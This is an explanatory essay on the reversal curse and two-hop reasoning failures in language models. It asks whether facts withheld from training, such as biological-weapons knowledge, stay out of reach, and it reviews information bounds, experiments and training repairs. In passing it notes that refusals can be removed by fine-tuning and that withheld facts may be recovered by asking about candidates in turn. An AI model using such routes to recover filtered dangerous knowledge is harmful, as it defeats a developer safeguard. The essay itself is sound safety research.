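# Reversal and two-hop failures in language models, and whether withheld facts stay out of reach

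## What withholding training data can guarantee in theory

Data withholding, also called data filtering, means leaving chosen material out of the text a language model is trained on, so that the model does not learn it. Developers consider it mainly for dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons. Nobody can extract knowledge that a model never learned, whereas the usual alternative, training a finished model to refuse, leaves the knowledge inside it. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a forum post about a filtering experiment, points out that anyone who can download a model's files can remove the refusals with a little further training.

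A developer can delete every sentence that states a fact and still leave sentences that imply it. A fact is stated if some training document gives it in writing, and implied if it follows from the documents although none of them contains it.

Language models, however, have been oddly bad at using what their training text implies. In the reversal curse, a model trained on "A is B" fails to produce A when given B. A two-hop question, such as "where was Russ's spouse born?", needs two facts in sequence, and models have often failed such questions while answering each half correctly. The unnamed middle item, here Russ's spouse, is called the bridge entity. If these failures are deep and lasting, withholding facts from the training data gives more protection than logic alone would suggest.

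### How a language model stores and uses a fact

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training nudges the model towards a lower loss, which Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, write as the average over training texts of

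−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came. A token that the model is trained to predict is a prediction target, as opposed to one that it only reads as context.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers (billions in a large model) that determine how it turns input into probabilities. The model keeps no separate copy of the documents. Its parametric knowledge is whatever it can produce from the weights alone, without documents or search. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much knowledge fits in the weights by training models on biographies of invented people. They found about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. (One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both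 answers are equally likely.) They estimate that at 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. Lack of space is therefore a poor explanation when a model fails to give a person's birthplace.

A forward pass runs the input once through the model's layers, which are stages of arithmetic in a fixed order, and produces the next token. The number of layers is the same however hard the question is, so if the model combines facts before writing the first word of its answer, it must do so within those layers. Combining facts this way, without written steps, is called latent reasoning.

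Chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer; "thinking" is the same thing in models trained to do it at length. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so later passes can use what earlier ones worked out. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) illustrates the difference between answering directly and using chain of thought with the question "Who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born?" A model may answer "Camilo José Cela" at once, or it may first write that Swift was born in 1989 and then name that year's winner.

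### The information bound

Call the withheld fact F, the training data that remain after withholding D, and the finished weights W. Information theory treats F as a random quantity: someone who has seen nothing yet considers several values possible, each with some probability. The entropy H(F) measures that uncertainty in bits, and for n equally likely values it equals log₂ n. H(F|D) is the uncertainty left, on average, to a reader who has studied D and drawn every conclusion from it. The difference is the mutual information,

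I(F;D) = H(F) − H(F|D),

which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) glosses as the reduction in uncertainty about one quantity due to knowledge of the other.

The fact shapes the data and the data shape the weights, in the order F → D → W. The arrows carry an assumption: once D is fixed, the value of F makes no further difference to W. Random starting weights and a shuffled order of documents are harmless here, since neither depends on F. A developer who tuned the model on test questions about F would break the assumption, unless those questions count as part of D. Where it holds, the data processing inequality applies:

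I(F;W) ≤ I(F;D).

The weights cannot hold more information about the fact than the data did.

When I(F;D) is zero, the guarantee holds for every architecture and model size. Birthdays come close to this case. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, class birthdays absent from the training data as inherently unlearnable, with 364 wrong dates for every right one. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had earlier used "arbitrary" for facts whose truth cannot be determined from the training data.

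At the other extreme, D still determines F. Then H(F|D) is zero, I(F;D) equals H(F), and the inequality reduces to I(F;W) ≤ H(F). This holds for any weights, including weights that encode the fact perfectly, so the bound gives no protection.

Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies contain both extremes. Each person's birth city is chosen at random from a list of 200, independently of everything else, so it carries log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information. Deleting it throughout the data makes it unrecoverable. The city where the person works is the location of the employer's headquarters, so even if it is deleted, it can be inferred from the employer's name and a colleague's biography.

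Suppose Nora Feld's birthplace is one of eight equally likely cities, so H(F) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The developer removes every sentence that names Trieste as her birthplace but leaves in two others: "Nora Feld was born in the city where the Aldous Observatory stands" and "The Aldous Observatory stands in Trieste". If either sentence alone leaves all eight cities equally likely, each carries 0 bits about the birthplace, but together they carry 3. A filter that judged each document separately by how much it reveals about the birthplace would let both sentences through.

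With both sentences in D, the bound allows the full 3 bits. Suppose we ask a model trained on D for the birthplace and score it by the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the right city. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the eight cities names the right city one time in eight. It scores 3 bits, the same as someone who has read nothing, so it has recovered 3 − 3 = 0 bits. A model that always puts half its probability on the right city scores 1 bit, so it has recovered 2.

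The weights of the first model may still contain the birthplace, because the model may have stored both sentences perfectly. In that case I(F;W) is the full 3 bits, since someone with enough time could extract the two sentences from the weights and combine them. The information is lost between the weights and the answer. Mutual information is the same whether a fact is stored explicitly or has to be worked out from other stored facts.

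For many dangerous subjects, the bound guarantees even less than it does for Nora Feld. A corpus that keeps the textbooks already determines whatever follows from general chemistry and physics, so withholding the specific documents doesn't guarantee that this knowledge stays out of reach. Practical know-how that people found only by trial and error is closer to a birthday, so withholding it gives a meaningful guarantee in theory. Most real subjects presumably mix the two kinds of knowledge, and the formula doesn't give the proportions.

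The guarantee also covers only the model's weights. If a user pastes the missing document into the prompt, or the model can search the web, it can get F from those sources. Its answer is then limited by the information in the training data and the supplied material together.

A valid upper bound can be far above what training achieves. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, tried using a data-processing bound to estimate how much new knowledge they could write into a compressed model, and found it loose by five orders of magnitude. Their bound concerns the size of an update, so that figure does not apply to withheld facts, but the result is a reason not to treat an upper bound as a prediction.

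### Information that a limited learner can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code. To anyone with ordinary means they are noise. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the learner is able to run. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V achieves on Y when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it achieves without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

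I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the data processing inequality no longer holds for usable information. Decrypting the messages doesn't increase the mutual information, but it raises the usable information from almost zero to a substantial amount. This doesn't contradict the inequality, which applies to mutual information.

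In the birthplace example, let V contain only predictors that can look up a single stored sentence. Neither sentence names Feld's city, so H_V(F|D) stays at 3 bits and the usable information is 0. Writing out "Nora Feld was born in Trieste" as an extra step adds no information for an unlimited reader, but it lets the same weak predictors use all 3 bits, just as decrypting the coded message makes its information usable.

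Unlike mutual information, usable information can also differ by direction. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* with a cellular automaton, a row of binary cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. They trained models to predict the row eight steps later from the starting row, and to predict the starting row from the later one. On the same data, the loss fell to the theoretical minimum in the forward direction but stayed above it in reverse.

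This makes the reversal curse less paradoxical but does not explain it. Running that automaton backwards is believed to be hard for any efficient algorithm, whereas anyone who can see the sentence "A is B" can easily reverse it. If a model cannot reverse the sentence from its weights, the cause must be how training stored it.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity. Among all programs that run within a given time limit, one gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and whatever it fails to predict. Epiplexity is the length of that program, and it measures the structure that a learner with that much computation can extract. Their motivating case is AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned chess from the rules, without human games. The rules and the learning procedure take little space to write down, and an unlimited reasoner could derive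 good play from them, so under classical theory the trained system contains almost no new information. Yet its weights hold megabytes of learned strategy, so withholding all chess games from AlphaZero but not the rules would have withheld very little.

Both measures depend on the learner, which makes them awkward to apply to withholding. Enlarging V can only lower the best achievable loss or leave it unchanged. In the birthplace example, the starting uncertainty is 3 bits for any learner that can treat the eight cities as equally likely, so a more capable learner can use at least as much information as a weaker one. A result of 0 usable bits for one class of models therefore doesn't guarantee 0 for a more capable class, whereas I(F;D) = 0 does.

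### The claim under test and the routes to an implied fact

The claim is that real models leave so many implied facts unused that withholding works better than the information bound suggests. O'Brien's post reports that filtered models scored near chance on questions about biological risks. A commenter on the post wrote that filtering removes explicit knowledge but does not stop a model from reconstructing it from general science. The commenter saw two possibilities: language models may never manage such reconstruction, which looks like innovation, or the remaining text may hold enough "shadows" of the missing material, in news stories, fiction and ordinary engineering, to make reconstruction easy.

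A model's answers about Nora Feld's birthplace support the claim only if they are no better than chance and the model can reproduce both retained sentences on request. If the model fails because it never learned where the observatory stands, the failure is not evidence about its reasoning. The chance level also needs careful estimation, because a surname or a native language can favour one city over the other seven.

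A model could come to state an implied fact in three ways. In the first, thousands of training updates on related documents change the weights so that the model gives the conclusion directly. Evans gives the example of a model that was trained to make risky financial choices, on data that never mentioned risk, and afterwards described itself as risk-loving. Treutlein and colleagues warned in 2024 that models might piece together censored knowledge from scattered hints in this way.

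The two facts could also stay separate in the weights until someone asks. The model would then have to get from Feld to the observatory and from the observatory to Trieste within the forward pass, before it produces the first token of the answer. Evans uses the term out-of-context reasoning both for this and for conclusions formed in training, since in both cases the steps appear nowhere in the prompt or the output. The two are hard to tell apart from the output, because the model answers "Trieste" either way.

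The model could also work the fact out in writing. It recalls and writes down that Feld was born where the Aldous Observatory stands, and then needs only one more stored sentence to finish. Each forward pass has less to do than in either of the silent routes, and the model can take more steps when a problem needs them. Unlike the silent routes, this one also leaves text that a developer can read or block.

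## The reversal experiments: trained on "A is B", asked for "B is A"

Reversing a fact is one of the shortest inferences a model could fail to make. "Daphne Barrington directed this film" and "the director of this film is Daphne Barrington" have the same content, so a model that has stored one needs no second fact to infer the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models make this inference and named the failure.

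### Invented celebrities

The facts had to be new to the models, because otherwise nobody could tell which order the training data had used. Berglund and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, which they paired at random. Daphne Barrington, for example, became the director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". The researchers divided the facts into three sets of 30. The first set always put the name first, the second always put the description first, and the third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings for each order used, and each document was one short sentence about one person.

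They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, which means that they continued the training of an existing model on new text. For the test they used ten wordings per fact that they had kept out of the training data, and they counted only exact matches. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored as follows:

| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
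| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because a model can match a name exactly more easily than a long description.

Exact matching could hide partial learning, so Berglund and colleagues also tested the name-first facts by giving the model a description and comparing the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. Across four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, they found no statistically significant difference in any run. With 30 names per run, the tests could have missed a small effect, but in 11 of the 12 runs the correct name was, on average, slightly less likely than the random one. By the measure applied to Nora Feld's birthplace, these models recovered about 0 bits.

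The reversal failure persisted through many attempts to overcome it. Model size made no difference, although the largest GPT-3 has 500 times as many weights as the smallest one tested. Neither did trying 20 combinations of training settings or switching to Llama-1, Meta's family of openly available models. The training data included 30 wordings of each fact, because earlier work had found that paraphrases help models generalise, and a set of facts in both orders, to teach the models that such facts reverse. Even with 100 facts per set and 100 wordings of each, 40,000 documents in all, the smallest GPT-3 scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse.

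They also tried prompt tuning, which trains a short prefix to the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. After they trained the prefix on a single fact, the correct description made the name no easier to predict than somebody else's description did. In the discussion under *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, the forum post that introduced the paper, a reader pointed to a report that GPT-3.5 could reverse made-up facts about Tom Cruise. One of the paper's authors replied that training on a single name may make the model produce "Tom Cruise" more often whatever the question, an effect that comparing descriptions controls for.

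Yet the same GPT-3 models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. Given the fact in one order and three worked examples, models of every size scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one direction. So the models could make the inference but did not apply it to facts they had learned in training.

### Instructions in the wrong order

Another experiment used instructions instead of descriptions. Berglund and colleagues paired 1,100 questions with answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web". They trained some Llama-1 models on instructions of the form "Answer Q with A", and others on instructions of the form "Answer with A when you see Q". For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, to demonstrate what the instructions meant.

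On the remaining 100 pairs, models trained on question-first instructions answered correctly more than 80% of the time, while those trained on answer-first instructions did so less than 7% of the time. Berglund and colleagues attribute even those correct answers to chance, since a model can sometimes be right by giving an answer it learned for a related question.

The instructions also help answer an objection from several forum readers, that a model should perhaps be slow to reverse sentences with "is" because "the apple is red" does not imply "red is the apple". "Answer with A when you see Q" does not have this ambiguity, and each description in the celebrity experiment fitted only one person. Berglund and colleagues replied that even a model uncertain whether the sentence reversed should have made the right name somewhat more likely.

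### Celebrities and their parents

The best-known numbers come from the weakest experiment, in which Berglund and colleagues did no training. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 each parent and asked for a child. It succeeded only 33% of the time, even though they asked ten times and counted a single correct answer as success. For example, GPT-4 could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not identify Tom Cruise as her son.

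This evidence is indirect because Berglund and colleagues could not check GPT-4's training data. They suspect that it rarely mentions the parent before the celebrity. The comparison is also lopsided because the reverse questions cover only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the forward direction. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about individuals, which could make it refuse questions about a celebrity's mother. Berglund and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Llama-1 models without such training, and these were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

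The two names also differ in how much text surrounds them. *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (2023), a researcher's blog post, argues that a model learns to recall many facts from "Tom Cruise" because they help it predict its training text, whereas "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is so rare that learning facts to go with it would barely improve prediction. On this account the failure is one of recall, and a stranger asked about her without any context would do no better. One of the paper's authors later agreed that the example was badly chosen, after a forum comment that Cruise's mother goes by more than one name. Rarity can't explain the failure with invented celebrities, though, because Daphne Barrington and her film appeared in the same training sentences, equally often.

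### The same failure in pretraining

Two groups working independently in 2023 had evidence against one forum reader's prediction that the order of A and B would matter less, or not at all, if strong models learned the facts during pretraining. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Fine-tuning comes later and adds comparatively little.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to pretrained models with up to 52 billion weights. An influence function estimates how much adding a training passage would change the probability of a given output, without retraining the model. When the prompt was "The first President of the United States was" and the output was "George Washington", the most influential passages consistently mentioned the office before the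 name.

One experiment tested whether the order itself mattered by calculating the influence of different sentences about Zorald Pfaff, an invented first president of the Republic of Astrobia. Rewording a sentence barely reduced its influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell, and it made no difference whether the sentence mentioned the presidency at all, so the remaining influence came from the words "Zorald Pfaff" and not from the information about him. The pattern was the same for an invented substance, gleem.

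Translation did too. For a prompt that asks for English to be put into Mandarin, the most influential passages mostly had English text followed by its Mandarin translation. Swapping the two halves cut the influence by at least a factor of ten, according to Grosse and colleagues. (In the example that they print in full, the fall is smaller, from 0.116 to 0.030, but Mandarin text alone scores 0.020.)

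Grosse and colleagues note that their method estimates the effect of small changes around the final weights, so it could miss a process by which models learn to generalise across word orders during training.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on invented biographies, 100,000 in the main experiment, that all began with the person's name. They asked the models for the name given some of the other details. In the easiest version, they gave every detail, from birth date to employer, and asked only for the first name. They included reverse questions and answers about half of the people in the training data and tested the models on the other half. Accuracy was close to zero. It stayed close to zero when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled, when the full name opened every sentence, and when they used 50 times as many people and models 5.5 times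 the size.

This result is harder to explain away than the fine-tuning one, because the models had learned the biographies from the start and had seen answers to reverse questions about tens of thousands of people, which gave them every chance to learn the task. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some of the details before the name. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period". Their experiments support a narrower claim, that the models cannot do this for facts that the training text gives in only one order.

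Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. They offer this result only as an illustration, because they had no control over GPT-4's training data. A person who knew the novel by heart would probably also find the backward task much harder.

### When the answer is among the options

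Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, reused Berglund's celebrity facts, each stated in only one order, but changed the questions. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights and asked them open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives the range of scores across the six models. Open answers are scored by the share of the expected words they contain. Guessing would score about 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

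| Order in training | Open, same order | Open, reverse | Multiple choice, same order | Multiple choice, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 91.5–97.4% | 0.3–3.9% | 65.3–74.7% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description, then name | 84.6–94.2% | 4.9–11.1% | 22.3–31.4% | 24.2–28.2% |

The open questions reproduce the reversal curse. But when the training facts put the name first, models that could not produce "Daphne Barrington" picked her out of four names about as often as they matched names to descriptions, the direction they were trained on, so they had learned something usable about the link.

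The bottom row is stranger because a model trained on facts that put the description before the name could answer "Uriah Hawthorne" when asked directly who composed "Abyssal Melodies", yet choose Leona Hargrove when his name was one of the options. Two 70-billion-parameter models behaved similarly.

Lin and colleagues attribute both results to the models' tendency to start from names when recalling facts. They prompted four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer, and the recalled fact began with a name in at least 70% of cases, usually far more. This works for name-first facts, because a model can start from each name in the options, recall the description and check which one fits. It fails for description-first facts, because those facts never started with the name in training. Longer training did not change this tendency. Adding worked multiple-choice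 questions to the training data helped only with the people in those questions.

Lin and colleagues take models' success with name-first facts as a counterexample to the claim that models cannot grasp that A and B are the same. But a model could also succeed by checking whether each of the four names in the options leads to the description, which is the direction it learned, without ever going from the description to the name.

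### What a failed reversal shows

Berglund and colleagues caution that a model might infer "B is A" and still not state it when prompted, because training teaches it to predict what people would write rather than what is true. A commenter on *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"* suggested that if 20,000 people say that A is B and none say that B is A, a model that imitates people well might conclude that it is not supposed to say that B is A.

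The experiments make that explanation unlikely. The training text for Berglund's third set of celebrities stated such facts in both orders, and Allen-Zhu and Li's training data included many correct reverse answers. A model that was good at imitation should have followed those examples. It would also be odd for a model to hide the right name by making it just as likely as a random one. Berglund and colleagues therefore describe the result as a failure to learn from a pattern in text, more than a failure of logic. When "A is B" appears in text, "B is A" is more likely to appear too, but training on the first sentence did not teach the models to expect the second.

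As with Nora Feld's birthplace, the weights may still hold the fact. A model that correctly answers "Who is Daphne Barrington?" lacks only a way to retrieve her name when asked about the film. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) find signs that even models trained to answer in both directions store the two directions as separate entries.

The reversal curse therefore gives withheld facts only narrow protection. It does not hinder a user whose question follows the order of the training text. It could hinder someone who knows what a substance does and wants its name, but only if the training documents always give the name first. This condition is hard to meet because large training sets tend to state useful facts many times and in different orders, as Berglund and colleagues note. A recent or obscure finding is more likely to meet it.

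A user with a shortlist could get around even that by asking about each candidate in turn. Sometimes the model can supply the list. One forum reader found that GPT-4 usually identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son if first told to list famous celebrities and their mothers. Invented celebrities are harder to find this way. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that, on Berglund's dataset, standard fine-tuning still fails with 16 attempts at each question, and that extra computation at answer time raises the success rate but leaves first-try accuracy low.

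## Why training stores one direction, and what supplies the other

For a language model, "A is B" and "B is A" are separate prediction problems. When a model trains on "Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'", the loss falls if the model gives the title a higher probability after the name. Answering the reverse question requires the name to be probable after the title, which the loss on this sentence doesn't measure. The model also has to predict the name, but only from the words before it, which don't include the title.

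Training never teaches the reverse direction explicitly. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows why learning one direction does not also teach the reverse in models small enough to analyse mathematically, even though both directions use the same weights and a change that helps one could help the other.

### What one training step changes

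Their simplest model reads one token and predicts the next. In the easiest case its weights form a table Θ, with a row for each token it can read and a column for each token it can predict. The entry Θᵢⱼ is the score of token j after token i, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. The loss on a training pair "i, then j" is

−Θᵢⱼ + log Σₖ exp(Θᵢₖ).

Only row i appears in this formula, so a training step raises Θᵢⱼ, lowers the other scores in row i and leaves every other row unchanged. The reverse question depends on Θⱼᵢ, which is in row j.

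Zhu and colleagues also let the model see every other pair in both orders, so that it could in principle pick up the rule that pairs reverse. This doesn't help, because the reversed examples change only the rows of their own tokens. In a more realistic version, each token is a random vector with many dimensions. The vectors overlap slightly, so an update for one pair leaks a little into others. Even then, with high probability and at every time t in training,

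L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε,

where L is the training loss and L_rev is the loss on the one reversed pair that the model never saw. The number ε can be as small as one likes if the vectors have enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, training that cuts L to 1% of its starting value leaves L_rev at 95% or more of its own.

The result also covers a model that learned reversal in earlier training, as long as it starts near chance on the new pairs. This fits the experiments on invented celebrities, where training on some facts in both orders did not help the model reverse the others. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer (the transformer is the standard design for language models) and find the same asymmetry in experiments with deeper ones. A loss that treated both directions alike would avoid the problem, but they point out that it would also teach a model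 to write "tall is John" after reading "John is tall".

### Two couples in a table

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, analyse a one-layer transformer that reads a name and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and predicts another name. They fix its attention so that the name and the relation count equally, and train only the weights that turn the input into scores. These weights are a product of two matrices, and training tends towards the product with the smallest nuclear norm that still scores each correct answer at least 1 higher than every alternative. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is small when a few simple patterns make up the matrix.

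Suppose the training data are "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Carol's husband is Dan". Solving the minimisation for these two couples gives the scores below, up to an overall scale. The rows are names in the question and the columns are possible answers.

| | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | −1/12 | −1/12 | 7/12 | −5/12 |
| **Carol** | −1/12 | −1/12 | −5/12 | 7/12 |
| **Bob** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
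| **Dan** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top right block holds the forward facts, which link each woman to her husband. The reverse facts would have to be in the bottom left block, which contains only zeros.

The word "husband" adds 1/6 to each man's score and subtracts 1/6 from each woman's. When asked for Alice's husband, the model gives Bob a score of 7/12 + 1/6 = 3/4 and everybody else −1/4, so Bob leads by 1. Ma and colleagues assume that "wife" has the opposite effect to "husband", an idealised version of a pattern that researchers have often found in trained models. So when asked for Bob's wife, the model gives the two men −1/6 each and Alice and Carol 1/6 each, which correctly favours the women but leaves them tied.

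Ma and colleagues prove that this tie occurs with any number of couples, provided the minimisation has a single solution. Bob's row is empty because Bob appeared in training only as an answer. The model never had to predict anything after his name, so filling the row would only have increased the norm.

### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues repair this by adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", which they call an identity bridge. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but the researchers prove that adding them makes the one-layer model rank the right wife first. In the two-couple example, Alice now leads Carol by about 0.44 when the question is about Bob.

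This works because of the preference for simple patterns. The new sentences force the model to link each woman to herself and each man to himself, so three of the four blocks now group people by couple. Repeating the pattern in the fourth block is simpler than leaving it out, because it gives a lower nuclear norm. For example, a two-by-two table with a 1 in three of its cells has a nuclear norm of √5, about 2.24, if the last cell is 0, but only 2 if it is 1.

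Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned a version of Llama with 1 billion weights on 100 randomly matched couples, and separately on 100 pairs of parent and child. Training on the forward facts alone gave 0% on reverse questions, and the identity bridge raised this to about 50%. The method was fragile, however:

- The plain sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did nothing for reversal. It worked only when they replaced it with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated the forward facts, with six copies giving the best result.
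- Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were numbers that took up one token, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names.
- It also depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights during training. Accuracy was 12% at a setting of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.
- The models tended to learn a shortcut and answer that the wife of Bob is Bob.

Ma and colleagues present this as the first method to break the reversal curse without reversed data or a change to the training procedure. The claim is fair in that Alice's name never follows Bob's in the training text. But the sentence that made the difference trains the model to answer "Alice" to a question about a wife, which is part of what answering a reverse question requires.

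A data-withholding filter would have no reason to remove sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". They leave H(F|D) unchanged but increase the usable information for this small model. Ordinary text probably contains few of them. Ma and colleagues trained on the facts and the bridge together, so their experiments do not show that someone could unlock facts in a finished model by adding such sentences later.

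### Training on reversed text

A more direct repair is to train the model on its text backwards as well as forwards, as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. The model still reads from left to right, but in the reversed copy the film comes before its director, so the model has to predict the director from the film. They compare the reversed text to a second language, and hope that what a model learns in it carries over to ordinary English.

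How well reversal works depends on which units of text are reversed. Reversing every word turns "Daphne Barrington" into "Barrington Daphne", an order people won't use when asking about her. Golovneva and colleagues therefore also tried two other methods. One keeps names intact, and the other cuts the text into random segments and reverses only the order of the segments. In a test with made-up code names, word-by-word reversal gave 95.8% accuracy on two-word names but 2.0% on five-word names. Keeping names intact gave 100% on both, and standard training gave 0%.

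Reversal with intact names let a model recover 99.0% of full names from Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies when the question gave all six details. The model scored 0% when given only a birth date, even where the date should have narrowed the search a great deal. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the name comes after all the details in the reversed biography, so the model ties it to the whole set rather than to any one detail. A user who knows only one property of a withheld substance would be in a similar position.

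They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama model on invented celebrities like those Berglund and colleagues used. With random segments, accuracy on reverse questions rose from 0% to 99.0% for facts that put the name first, and from 4.0% to 70.0% for facts that put the description first. Keeping only names intact raised accuracy on the description-first facts only to 6.0%, because the answer to the reverse question is a long description, which that method had reversed word by word.

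The gains from pretraining were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues trained one model with 1.4 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text, and others on 1 trillion tokens in both directions, to keep the computation equal. They then gave the models the names of real celebrities' parents and asked for the children, allowing ten attempts. The standard model succeeded 3.9% of the time and the best reverse-trained one 10.4%. All of these models were weak, and none scored above 4.5% on the forward questions. On standard benchmarks, the random-segment model averaged 48.8%, compared with 49.4% for the standard model with the same computation and 47.5% for a standard model trained on the same 1 trillion tokens once, forwards. A developer who is short of text therefore has a commercial reason to train in both directions, regardless of the effect on withheld facts.

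### Filling in blanks

Some models learn by filling in blanks, using the words on both sides. If the blank covers Daphne Barrington's name, the model has to predict it from the film, which comes later in the sentence. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested whether this helps by fine-tuning GLM, a family of models that can train either way, on the invented celebrities. With ordinary next-token training, GLM scored 0% on reverse questions. With blanks, the version with 2 billion weights scored 88% and the one with 10 billion scored 74%. Since the models and the facts were the same, this is good evidence that the training objective matters.

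Lv and colleagues then adapted the method to Llama, which normally uses only the preceding text, by letting it use text on both sides during fine-tuning. The reverse score rose from 0% to 68% in the 7-billion-weight model and 72% in the 13-billion-weight one. After fine-tuning, the models still generated text from left to right. For facts that put the description first, the method made the right answer more probable but hardly increased the number of exact matches. Lv and colleagues suspect the models have learned that a name can have many true descriptions, and so do not reliably produce the one in the training data.

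Masked diffusion models extend blank-filling by starting with a text made up entirely of blanks and filling it in over several rounds, in any order. They show a weaker reversal curse, which is usually attributed to their training on blanks. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, argue that this explanation is incomplete. Training on "___ is B" teaches a model to recover A from a B on its right. The prompt "B is ___" puts B on the left, and it isn't obvious why the training should help there.

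Their answer is that the model stores what B implies separately from where B is. In a one-layer model, a token B at position j adds

αᵢⱼ · Y_AB

to the score of A at a blank in position i. The weight αᵢⱼ is the attention that the blank pays to B, and it depends on their positions. Y_AB measures how strongly B suggests A, and it is the same wherever B appears, provided the model encodes relative positions in the way most current models do. Jeon and colleagues prove that training on "___ is B" raises Y_AB. The question "B is ___" uses the same Y_AB, so it benefits as long as the blank still pays attention to B when B is on the other side. They prove that attention in the two arrangements is positively correlated on average, but only under statistical assumptions that they do not claim hold in practical models.

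One test of the account used sequences containing a lowercase letter, its capital and some filler. The lowercase letter always came first in training, but in the test it came second and was hidden. One-layer diffusion models scored between 34% and 56%, depending on sequence length, while a comparable left-to-right model scored 0%.

A further experiment changed only how the model encodes position. With learned absolute positions, which mix a token's position into what it contributes, the reverse score on sequences of ten tokens was 11.5%. With rotary encoding, the most common kind today, it was 43.1%. With ALiBi, which leaves the match between two tokens unchanged and only adds a penalty for distance, it was 99.8%. The theory predicts this order, so the case for it is stronger than the proofs alone would make it.

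Fine-tuning LLaDA, a large diffusion model, on parent-child facts in one order steadily raised the probability of the right answer in the other order, though that probability stayed lower than in the trained order. The theory does not cover how a model learns that "child" becomes "parent" when the order changes, or what stops it from reversing sentences it shouldn't.

### Two entries for one fact

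These repairs all make the model work out the source of a fact, the A in "A is B", from B. Coda-Forno and colleagues isolated this feature. They trained models to fill in blanks, using data that gave most facts in both directions but the test facts in only one. They then repeated the training without ever blanking out the source of a test fact, so the model never had to work out A from B for those facts. The table shows accuracy on reverse questions.

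| Test facts | BERT, trained with blanks | Left-to-right model, trained with blanks | Either model, source never blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
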